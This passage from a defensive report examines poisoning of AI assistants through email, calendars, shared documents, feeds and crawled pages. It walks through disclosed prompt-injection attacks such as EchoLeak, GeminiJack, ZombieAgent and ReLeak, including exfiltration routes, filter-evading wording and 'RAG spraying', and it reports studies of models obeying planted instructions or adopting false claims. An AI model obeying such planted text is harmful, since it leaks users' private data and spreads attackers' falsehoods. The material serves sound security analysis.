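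The simplest defence is to drop all public posts. When the researchers blocked the eight platforms, Co-STORM read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements. The quality of its reports, which another model graded from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The variety of its sources also fell slightly, from 0.604 to 0.585.

Zhang and colleagues count this as a loss of quality, but a drop of 0.04 points is tiny. They caution that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, so a report could lose all its first-hand experience and still score well. Blocking a fixed list of platforms also leaves smaller forums open to attackers.

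Tallowby would probably lose more than Co-STORM did, because a customer's forum post may contain the only working fix for an obscure error in Tallowby's software. A web agent that can't read Reddit can still use the rest of the web.

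## Email, calendar invitations and shared documents

Tallowby's staff want the assistant to search their own work too, so suppose the company connects it to their mailboxes and calendars as well as the shared drive. Strangers can add content to all of these sources. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email or a calendar invitation, and someone at another company can share a document with that employee. The sources still look internal because strangers can't read them.

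A connector often collects a whole mailbox or drive because nobody knows in advance which old message will hold an answer. This includes messages and files the employee hasn't opened. Suppose an attacker sends Tallowby an email on Friday evening claiming that its payment provider has a new bank account. The ingestion job copies the email that night. On Monday, an accounts clerk who hasn't read it asks the assistant for the provider's bank details and may get the attacker's.

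An attacker who organises a meeting can also edit its description after sending the invitation, and one who owns a document can rewrite it after sharing it. Split-view poisoning is therefore possible inside the company's own calendar and drive.

Permissions determine how many people a planted item can reach. If the assistant uses only content that the employee asking is allowed to read, an email to one person affects only that person's answers, but a document shared with the sales team can affect the answers everyone on the team gets.

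The best-documented attacks through these sources plant instructions that steal data. Researchers call them "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the planted item or follow a link. The victim only has to use the assistant as usual.

### GeminiJack

Gemini Enterprise is Google's AI assistant for companies, and Vertex AI Search is its platform for building search tools. In mid-2025, Noma, the company that found ForcedLeak, discovered a flaw in both and named it GeminiJack. The assistant uses RAG, and a company chooses the data sources once, after which the system can draw on them for every user's questions, as Noma's researchers explain in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

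The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker writes instructions into a Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email, and shares it with or sends it to someone at the company. The instructions tell Gemini to search for sensitive terms and to add the results to the web address of an image on the attacker's server.
2. An employee runs a routine search, such as "show me our budgets". If the planted document is about budgets, it is relevant to the search.
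3. Gemini retrieves the document, treats the instructions as part of the request, and searches the company's email, calendars and documents for the sensitive terms.
4. Gemini includes the image in its answer, and the data leaves when the employee's browser tries to load it, as in ForcedLeak.

The employee still gets the budget figures, so nothing seems wrong. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the attacker could share the document without triggering a notification and have Gemini search for words such as "salary" or "API key".

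Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, writes that a single planted item could extract years of email. That might be possible over many searches, but the model has to write the stolen data into its answers, which limits how much each one can leak.

Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model-driven process. According to Noma's report, the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, said in SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the fix would stop a poisoned document that was worded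 differently.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Only employees can use it, but an email from any outside address could make it leak data, as Ravia (2025) showed in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Ravia worked at Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security.

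The email had to get past several defences, including a Microsoft filter designed to detect planted instructions. To avoid detection, Aim Labs worded the instructions as if they were meant for the recipient and never mentioned AI. Such wording is hard to filter because ordinary work emails often give their readers instructions.

Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in certain formats. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams, the company's chat service, and a Teams server would fetch an outside address on request. The stolen data could therefore leave through Teams. The email also included an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, which kept Copilot from listing it as a source.

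Ravia's report describes in unusual detail how Aim Labs tried to make its email more likely to be retrieved. An email on one subject would reach Copilot only when someone asked about that subject, so Aim Labs sent a long email divided into parts. Each part was presented as a guide to a different topic, such as staff leave or training new employees, and contained the same instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

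At Tallowby's chunk size, a 2,000-word email would make 20 chunks. If the system retrieved each chunk for a different 1% of staff questions, part of the email would reach the model for 20% of questions. Spraying suits planted instructions because they can work whatever the employee asks, while a false bank account number is useful only when someone asks for bank details.

The researchers also found that they could move a text's embedding a long way by altering a few characters at random. With one OpenAI embedding model, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for two unrelated topics. They expected a language model to still understand the altered text. They didn't use this method against Copilot because they didn't know its embedding model, or even whether it used a vector database. The simpler email was retrieved for various topics without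 it, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft's June advisory, CVE-2025-32711, says that "AI command injection" allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers didn't need to install anything. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before the patch.

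Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. This is better evidence than an absence of complaints because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, though it has an interest in the answer. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, also records no attacks outside research.

### ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's connectors let it read services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. In September 2025, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported an attack called ZombieAgent to OpenAI. The attacker began by sending the user an email that contained instructions for ChatGPT. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the inbox live, without a vector database, followed the attacker's instructions and sent data out.

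Radware had already found a similar attack, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's deep-research feature. ThaiCERT's *ShadowLeak Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the report to 18 June 2025 and the patch to early August. The attack had ChatGPT add stolen data to the end of a web address. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it found them.

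ZombieAgent got around this rule. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the email supplied a set of complete web addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data, so a six-digit code took six requests.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The fix restricted ChatGPT from opening links from emails, with some exceptions (Particle.news, *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*), but ChatGPT could still read the emails.

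Radware's *ZombieAgent* also describes planting rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they would remain after the user deleted the email. The company demonstrated a way to spread the attack to other people. The "worm-like campaign" it warns of is hypothetical, and Radware sells security products.

A shared file can start the same kind of attack. In August 2025, researchers used a single planted document to make ChatGPT's connectors leak data from services such as Google Drive (OECD, *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, 2025).

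### Closing the entry and closing the exit

The programmer Simon Willison writes in a blog post that such an attack needs access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An assistant that can't read company files is of little use, so vendors have to remove one of the other two.

Some defenses keep an outsider's text from reaching the model, and others block a route by which data can leave after the model has read that text. Google's changes to retrieval fall somewhere between the two, because they apparently affect how the model treats the text after the system retrieves it.

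| Attack | Who could write | What the user did | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeminiJack | Anyone who could send an email or invitation, or share a document | Ran an ordinary search | Retrieval and indexing, with no details published |
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could send an email | Asked Copilot about a topic the email covered | The reported attack stopped working, but emails could still plant instructions in 2026 |
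| ZombieAgent | Anyone who could send an email | Asked ChatGPT to do a task in Gmail | The exit: ChatGPT could no longer freely open links from emails |

As far as is known, none of the three fixes stopped the assistant from reading outsiders' messages. Vendors have a good reason to allow this, since people connect their mailboxes so that the assistant can read what others send them. But, as with the Salesforce fixes, blocking the ways data can leak out doesn't protect the accounts clerk from a false bank account number.

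### ReLeak

In 2026, the team that found EchoLeak extracted data from Copilot in three new ways. Cato Networks, which had by then bought Aim Security, published the results on 3 December in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). As before, the attacks began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, which Microsoft's filter again failed to stop.

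Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the exits:

- Copilot put the data into an image address that passed through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing then contacted the attacker's server.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address with the data in it. Microsoft's background software later opened the address.
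- Copilot ran a program that sent the data out directly, from an environment that was supposed to have no outside network access.

Each exit worked without the others, so closing two would still have left the attacker a way out. The first exit closely resembles the one in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025, and it also served as an exit in another attack on Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed that attack in June. It required the victim to click a crafted link and did not use a planted email.

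The second exit could also leave the attacker's text in the company's own storage. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot saved the new file there. Copilot searches that storage when it answers questions, so if the file repeated the attacker's text, a later search might find it in what looked like an employee's document. Cato didn't report testing this.

Researchers at Cato, which sells products that protect AI systems, concluded that "too little progress" had followed EchoLeak. That is fair with regard to how malicious content gets in, but Microsoft did fix each route by which data could get out, and the fixes took effect before publication.

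| Attack | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Published | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 | None; Microsoft says no customers were affected |
| GeminiJack | May or June 2025 | By November 2025 | 8 December 2025 | No victims named |
| ZombieAgent | September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | No victims named |
| ReLeak | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | Cato knows of no affected customers |

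The uncertainty about GeminiJack probably comes from its discovery date, which Paganini gives as 05/06/25. Americans would read this as 6 May and most Europeans as 5 June. Either way, the flaws in the table stayed open for about one to six months after the vendors heard of them.

### Attempts in real email

News headlines can make research look like crime. In *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (2026) covers ReLeak under a headline describing it as a "campaign" to steal victims' data, but the "hackers" were Cato's researchers.

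Criminals do seem to be trying something similar. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, that also contained hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as designed to manipulate both the recipient and the assistant. This is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't establish that any assistant obeyed. Criminals lose almost nothing by adding such text to emails they would send anyway, so they may do it even if it rarely works.

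More assistants can now read these emails. In a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars. The same article describes Salt Labs' test of Manus, an agent that read Gmail live. Manus detected a plain malicious instruction and warned the user, but when the researchers disguised a harmless test program in an unusual coding style, Manus ran it before warning the user. Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw.

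### What closing the entry would cost

Tallowby could index only emails from its own staff, meetings they organised, and documents the company owns. This would block the direct route for the false bank details and every attack in the tables above. It would also stop the assistant from finding a customer's complaint or a contractor's latest draft, which may be what staff want from it.

A less drastic rule would keep outsiders' messages in the store but limit what the assistant can do after retrieving one. Ravia argues that an email from outside shouldn't be able to direct the model to the company's private data. Tallowby could apply this by blocking the assistant's access to confidential files when it answers questions about outside emails. It could also show the sender's address beside any claim taken from those emails, so the clerk might notice that the bank details came from a stranger.

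Both rules depend on knowing who wrote the text, which the sender's address doesn't always show. If a colleague forwards the false bank details to the accounts team, the attacker's words arrive in an email from inside Tallowby.

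## Web crawls and API feeds

Like a forwarded email, a data feed can make a stranger's words look as if they came from a trusted source, but it can do so with thousands of records at once. Tallowby's payroll partner supplies tax codes through an API, each with a short written description. If the partner lets its customers correct the descriptions, a customer could write that a code no longer applies, and Tallowby's ingestion job would store the claim as the partner's data.

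Three questions about a feed are easy to confuse:

1. Is the connection authentic, so that the text really comes from the supplier's server and nobody has changed it on the way?
2. Is the supplier honest?
3. Who writes the text that the supplier passes on?

API keys and encryption secure only the connection. An API key identifies the customer to the supplier. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the reply, and the certificate confirms that the server belongs to the right domain. The false tax description would pass all these checks because the partner's own server sent it. Tallowby can judge the partner's honesty from its contract and reputation, but it can find out who wrote a description only if the partner includes that information in the feed.

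### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to AI agents

In early December 2026, a developer was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider. After about an hour, some queries returned instructions for the agent instead of data. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text asked for the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, and the agent's own instructions and tools, none of which the queries needed.

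The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's API domain. The instructions appeared only when a request carried the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. Changing the version number in that string restored normal replies, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*. The developer ran these tests on one computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompt.

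The supplier's honesty is harder to judge. Alibaba Cloud said that a high rate of requests had triggered the prompt as a defence against suspected automated abuse, and that it would use the answers only for security. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete because the developer later received the same text after a single request, although the account may have been flagged after the earlier hour of heavy use. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data back.

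The agent read these replies live, without a vector database. An ingestion job could store such a reply if it treated everything the API returned as content. Tallowby could set its job to accept only records with the expected fields, such as a code, a rate and a description of limited length. That check would reject a 7,153-byte block of instructions, but not a false description in the right field.

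### Supplier documentation

The Context7 service gives AI coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. In February 2026, Noma reported a flaw in it called ContextCrush. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and add "custom rules" for AI assistants, which Context7 delivered unchanged, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. In Noma's test, the planted rules led an assistant to collect files that typically hold passwords and keys, send them to the attacker and delete files from the developer's computer.

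The connection to Context7 was authentic, and nothing suggests that Upstash, which runs it, was dishonest. Context7 was vulnerable because strangers could write the text. Upstash deployed a fix five days after Noma's report, and Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence of real attacks.

A similar service, Context Hub, accepts documentation from the public after its maintainers approve it. In LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if they approved a poisoned guide. In guides to two payment services, Stripe and Plaid, Shmueli told developers to install a nonexistent software package. An attacker could later publish malicious software under that name. The guides also included an instruction for the agent to list the package in the project's guidelines, a file that later AI sessions read.

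Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude model each worked from the guides 80 times:

| Model | Added the fake package to the project | Changed the guidelines | Warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (smallest) | 80 | 71 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 35 | 46 | 38 |
| Opus (largest) | 0 | 15 | 39 |

Opus never added the package to the program, but it changed the guidelines 15 times, all in the 40 runs on Stripe. After such a change, the false claim is in a file that appears to come from the company's own developers. If Tallowby indexed its code repositories, the assistant could retrieve the claim as an internal document long after Context Hub had removed the guide.

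The test favoured the attacker. Shmueli told the agents always to follow the setup steps in the documentation. The agents also fetched the guides live, so retrieval was certain, whereas a planted guide in a vector database would have to compete with the payment service's real documentation. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy, so the results don't show how easily a poisoned guide would get past the maintainers. Shmueli also develops a rival to Context Hub.

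### Vulnerability advisories

Companies subscribe to feeds of newly found software flaws so they can fix them quickly. One of the main feeds comes from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which includes an entry on the Context7 flaw, *CVE-2026-75130* (2026). The entry's source is a security company, VulnCheck, and NVD had not yet added its own assessment when it published the entry. VulnCheck rated the flaw medium severity (6.4 out of 10), while Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. An assistant that retrieved only one of these texts could give misleading advice about how urgent the fix was, even though neither author meant harm.

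The government web address therefore shows who published an entry, but not who checked it. But NVD names the source of each score, so an ingestion job can store that name with the text.

Some security advisories describe flaws that don't exist. The Next Web reports that nobody now has to reproduce a bug before an advisory is published. A coding agent that receives a fabricated advisory may look for a function that doesn't exist and change working code to fix the supposed flaw. Afek Berger of the software company JFrog points out that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to write but is still as much work to check.

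### Product catalogues and syndicated news

There is much less evidence for these two kinds of feed. A shop that sells other companies' goods often imports their product descriptions, so each manufacturer or marketplace seller can write text that the shop's assistant will read. There appear to be no publicly documented attacks by this route.

The nearest case involves a large retailer's shopping assistant, which could fetch outside websites to compare products. The security company Rein said it used this feature to begin an attack that ended with its own code running on the retailer's systems (SecurityInfoWatch, *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*). Rein reported the flaws in March 2026 and said in July that they were still unfixed. It hasn't named the retailer, so outsiders can't check the account. The assistant fetched the pages live, whereas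 a catalogue feed would put the text in the retrieval store in advance.

*Prompt injection via RSS* (2026) explains how an attack could work through a news feed in RSS, a common format websites use to publish their latest items for other programs to collect. Anyone who controls or breaks into a feed could put instructions in an item's title or description, and an AI tool that summarises the feed would read them. The article's reasoning is sound, but it is weak evidence that anyone has done this. A news agency's feed also reaches many customers, so one false item could enter many companies' stores before the agency corrected it. If their ingestion jobs missed the correction, the false version would remain, as with the deleted forum threads.

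### Ten instructions per million web addresses

Tallowby gets its suppliers' documentation with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically. A crawler can pick up text from site owners, advertisers and commenters, any of whom may have written instructions for AI systems.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common such instructions are. They took 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instructions. Targeted searches of two services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

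Only the Common Crawl figure can give a rate, because the other searches went looking for these phrases:

12,075 / 1,200 million URLs = about 10 per million

The instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. Many of the instructions would never enter a typical store. Site operators put 5,408 of them in HTTP headers, which are fields that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. A loader that keeps only the page's text would discard these, leaving 6,667 instructions, or 5.6 per million URLs. Some of the rest are in comments in the page's code, which loaders may also remove.

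Khodayari and colleagues also worked out who had written the instructions in the Common Crawl pages:

| Who wrote them | Instructions | Share | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| Third-party contributors, such as job advertisers | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

Users wrote fewer than 2% of the instructions, but those instructions appeared on 81 of the 285 websites, or 28%. The share of instructions understates users' importance because a site's operator can repeat one instruction on every page, while a comment usually appears on only one. A company that crawls a handful of suppliers' sites should care more about the share of websites, since it needs to know whether strangers can post on a site at all.

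Most of the instructions had little to do with company assistants. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by asking for nonsense such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 to expose automated visitors. Only about 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or website, and 13 to extract secrets. Some instructions had more than one purpose. Tallowby's crawler could still pick up an instruction that a supplier had written to annoy data scrapers.

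These instructions also tend to stay online. Of the pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction in that copy. A supplier's page that has contained an instruction for a year will probably still contain it at the next crawl.

The average of 10 per million, like an attacker's share of the store, is a poor guide to a targeted attack because the attacker would choose a page that Tallowby crawls.

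### Payloads on live websites

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by Forcepoint in April 2026, gives examples of what such instructions try to do. One gave an AI agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another directed agents to a donation page. Others told the agent to provide a secret API key, delete files, or visit a site's administration page. Four of the ten were in comments in the page's code, four used styling that hid them from readers, one was in the page's metadata, and the deletion command was in plain view.

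Sewani concludes that attackers are using prompt injection on the web and that shared templates suggest organised tools. The examples only partly support the first conclusion. One asks for a poem about corn, another tells the model to repeat the word "cows", and the request for the API key also mentions a "flag", the usual prize in hacking contests. The PayPal instruction looks more serious, but Forcepoint did not name a victim for any of the ten examples.

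The evidence for organised tools is weaker still. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions in their collection, but they saw no sign of coordination. Website owners may have copied a well-known phrase from one another.

Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, experiments, and attempts to keep AI agents away or promote a business. It saw few advanced attacks. Its count of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying numbers, so the rise could be a few extra pages or thousands.

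### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 differently worded instructions from those they had collected. They asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each instruction and gave them the page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Format | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
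| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text matters most for RAG because most loaders produce it. The next section explains how conversion to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The three smallest models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. The low rates for code and full responses are partly due to errors, because some pages were too long for a model to read at all.

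Larger models weren't always better at noticing the instructions. Medium-sized models pointed them out in 21% of trials, large ones in 14% and the smallest in 5%. Commercial models, whose makers don't publish their sizes, had the highest rate, at 25%. But in six trials a model identified the instruction and then obeyed it, for example by switching to German. Similarly, in some runs of Shmueli's test, Sonnet both warned about the fake package and added it to the project.

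These rates apply to one-off summaries of a single page. A RAG system retrieves chunks from several sources, so the model may see a planted instruction without the rest of its page, or alongside other text that could reduce its effect. The trials also used crude instructions already on the web. The attacks on Gemini Enterprise and Copilot used instructions that researchers wrote for each product, which would probably succeed much more often.

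### Why a keyword search misses false statements

Planted instructions often share a few phrases. A search can look for these, but only 43% of the matches in Common Crawl were real instructions, because security articles quote the same phrases as warnings. Sewani points out that the text looks identical in both cases, so a program has to check whether the phrase is hidden and whether it addresses an AI system.

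False statements have no typical wording. If a page says that a payment service refunds its fee when a customer cancels an order, the sentence reads the same whether it is true, out of date or planted by a competitor. To recognise the false version, a search program would need the service's actual policy to check against, and similar information about every other subject on the web.

The rate of 10 per million therefore covers only indirect prompt injection. It underestimates even that, since the search could miss unusual phrasing, instructions in other languages, text in images, and pages that show instructions only to AI visitors. This kind of search can't measure knowledge poisoning, which may be far more or far less common on the web than prompt injection.

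### Poisoned Playbooks

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied false statements in software security, where people depend on text written by strangers. AI security agents look for weaknesses in software, often using public write-ups that explain how someone broke into a program. They may also read advisories, blogs, discussion threads and collections of sample attacks. Anyone can publish in many of these places, and they may be the only sources on a newly discovered flaw.

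The researchers built an agent that searched a store of 8,651 security write-ups using combined keyword and vector search. They then wrote false write-ups, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. These contained no instructions to the model. A typical one described how its author had solved a problem, explained why the correct method supposedly failed, and offered a different method that didn't work.

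The researchers mainly measured whether the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the false write-up. In the first tests, they gave the write-up directly to the model, so it did not have to be retrieved. The tasks were practice hacking challenges, mostly documented in Korean, for which the model had no competing write-up. Claude adopted the false claim in all 5 challenges in this comparison, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all 9 of theirs.

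Other tests had mixed results, which Park and colleagues explain by the evidence available to the agent. Let S be the material the agent can inspect, such as a program's code, and K what the model already knows:

| Level | What can settle the claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | The agent rejected the false claim |
| 2 | K, but not S | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones adopted |
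| 3 | Neither | The agent adopted the false claim |

Level 3 claims are usually about how outside software behaves when it runs. An agent could sometimes check such a claim by running the software, but none tried.

The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. The model rejected the claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021. It adopted all seven level 3 claims about flaws disclosed after its training data ended. It rejected the remaining claim, about the database software Redis, although an earlier Claude model had adopted that claim.

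The result was seven out of seven, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 100%. The researchers also assigned the levels partly based on what the model did, so the close match between levels and outcomes is weaker evidence than it appears. The test would have been better if they had assigned every level before running the model.

In the complete system, the false write-ups often ranked at or near the top of the search results, but some still failed. In one challenge, the agent retrieved the false write-up but rejected its claim after finding contrary evidence in the program's code. The researchers had put the write-ups in a private copy of the store and removed correct ones where necessary, so these tests don't show how often a public post would reach a working agent. The tests better represent the first days after a flaw becomes public than a well-known subject.

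Tallowby's tax codes could be at level 3 too. The assistant can't inspect the payroll partner's system, and the model's training data may not cover a code introduced last month. If the partner's feed is the only source in the store, no other chunk can contradict a false description.

Two defences helped in the security tests. When Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could check from those it couldn't, adoption of false claims fell from 100% to about zero in five challenges where the agent could fall back on the program's code. Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption, but only when the store contained a correct one. An attacker could weaken that defence by publishing the same false claim in several places, although the researchers didn't test this.

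The assistant could tell customers when a tax code's description comes only from the partner's feed. Tallowby could also compare new descriptions with the tax authority's published list before storing them, which would catch the false claim that a code no longer applies.

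## How loaders and chunking hide who wrote a text

An assistant can warn a customer that a claim comes only from a partner's feed, or from a stranger, if that information is still attached to the text when the model reads it. By default, common ingestion tools usually don't keep it attached.

Suppose a product page on Tallowby's website covers backups. Staff wrote the 198-word description, which advises users to keep a copy of their accounts on a separate drive. Below it, under the heading "Customer comments", a stranger has posted 60 words claiming that the software copies everything to Tallowby's servers each night, so users can delete their own copies.

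Visitors can easily tell the two apart. The comment is in a grey box with a username and a date, and the page's code puts it in a separate container.

### From the page to the chunk

LangChain is a popular toolkit for building applications with language models. Its basic web loader returns all the text on a page as one string. The grey box and the container aren't text, so the loader drops them. It keeps the heading, username and date, but only as plain text mixed in with the rest.

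The loader also saves four pieces of metadata (information stored alongside the text): the page's address, title, description and language. None of them names an author, and the address is misleading because it gives Tallowby's own website as the source of the stranger's comment.

Some tools can identify comments but still mix them with the main text. Trafilatura is another program that extracts text from web pages. Its guide, *With Python*, describes a function that returns the main text and the comments separately, but the program's usual function includes comments by default and produces plain text without metadata. A developer who knows the comments are there can exclude them with one setting.

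Suppose Tallowby's engineers next clean the text by deleting short lines that contain only names, dates or button labels, because these would clutter the store. This removes the username and date but leaves the heading.

The remaining text has 198 + 2 + 60 = 260 words. Splitting it into 100-word chunks gives two full chunks and one of 60 words. The heading "Customer comments" ends the second chunk, and the third contains only the comment, with no sign that a customer wrote it.

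Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap so that each keeps some context. With an overlap of 20 words, the third chunk would contain the last 38 words of the description, the heading and the whole comment. The heading would stay with the comment, but the chunk would have two authors, so no single author label would be correct.

Other connectors lose authorship in similar ways. An older copy of LangChain's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes a loader for Trello, where teams track tasks on cards. The loader adds the text of all the comments to the card's own text after the label "Comments:", without the commenters' names. If a card has a long discussion, the later chunks wouldn't include that label.

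### Why similarity search can't restore the distinction

An embedding model normally receives only a chunk's text. If a Tallowby employee and a stranger wrote exactly the same sentence, the two embeddings would be identical, and no later calculation could identify the author from the embedding alone.

A stranger's comment has its own wording, and its embedding may contain traces of an informal style, but an attacker can avoid this by copying the manual's style. Similarity search isn't designed to detect such traces. The comment may well rank first for the question "Can I delete my old backups?" because it answers the question more directly than the description does.

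To act on authorship reliably, a system has to keep the author's name in a separate field beside the embedding, where a program can check it exactly. Adding the name to the text before embedding it isn't enough. LlamaIndex, another RAG toolkit, does this with any metadata a developer sets. A chunk labelled as Tallowby's might then move slightly closer to questions that mention Tallowby, but the name would affect the embedding only as one more subject, like backups or licence keys.

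### Two passages in one prompt

LangChain has a ready-made function for putting retrieved chunks into a prompt. By default it uses only the text of each chunk, according to a copy of the documentation, DataStax's *langchain.chains.combine_documents.stuff.create_stuff_documents_chain*. The current reference page, LangChain's *create_stuff_documents_chain*, still lists the template that could add metadata as optional. Unless the developer supplies one, even the page's address doesn't reach the model. It might read:

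> The software saves a copy of your accounts each time you close it. Keep at least one copy on a separate drive in case your computer fails. The software also copies your accounts to Tallowby's servers every night, so you can delete your own copies to free up space.

Tallowby's staff wrote the first passage and the stranger wrote the second. Even a careful person who saw only these lines couldn't tell who wrote which. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model may interpret retrieved documents as trusted context. Putting both passages in the correct message role would mark them as retrieved text, but it wouldn't distinguish the staff's passage from the stranger's.

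None of these tools keeps an author by default:

| Tool | Metadata it keeps by default |
|---|---|
| LangChain's web loader | Address, title, description, language |
| Trafilatura's plain-text output | None |
| LlamaIndex's file reader | Path, name, type, size, dates |

These defaults are reasonable for general-purpose tools, since many web pages and files don't identify their authors consistently. But they mean a team has to add author information deliberately.

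### What a reader sees and what a loader extracts

The stranger's comment was visible on the page, but a file can also contain text that readers can't see, or show them something different from what the loader extracts.

A loader can extract text that human readers never see, because many formats store text separately from the rules for displaying it. Viewing software applies those rules, but a loader often reads the text and ignores most of them. The resulting plain text doesn't keep the original colour, size or position, so a hidden sentence looks like any other. This may partly explain why models obeyed instructions in web pages more often when they received plain text.

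*CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes several ways that the text people see can differ from the text software extracts, including comments in a web page's code that browsers don't display, and fonts that draw one letter while the file stores another. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that PDF separates display from extraction to support searching, copying and screen readers. The format is older than language models, and its specification doesn't require the displayed and extracted text to match.

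Some differences between what a file displays and what a loader returns involve no hidden text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it in thousands, as $1,000. Most loaders return the stored number. In another example, three text boxes on a slide read "Contractor indemnifies Client" from left to right, but some loaders return them in the opposite order, which reverses who indemnifies whom.

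At Tallowby, an employee might open a contractor's price list, find nothing wrong and approve it for the shared drive. The assistant would then answer from the text extracted from the file, which would carry the employee's approval even though the employee had checked only the displayed version.

### Tests of loaders from 2024 to 2026

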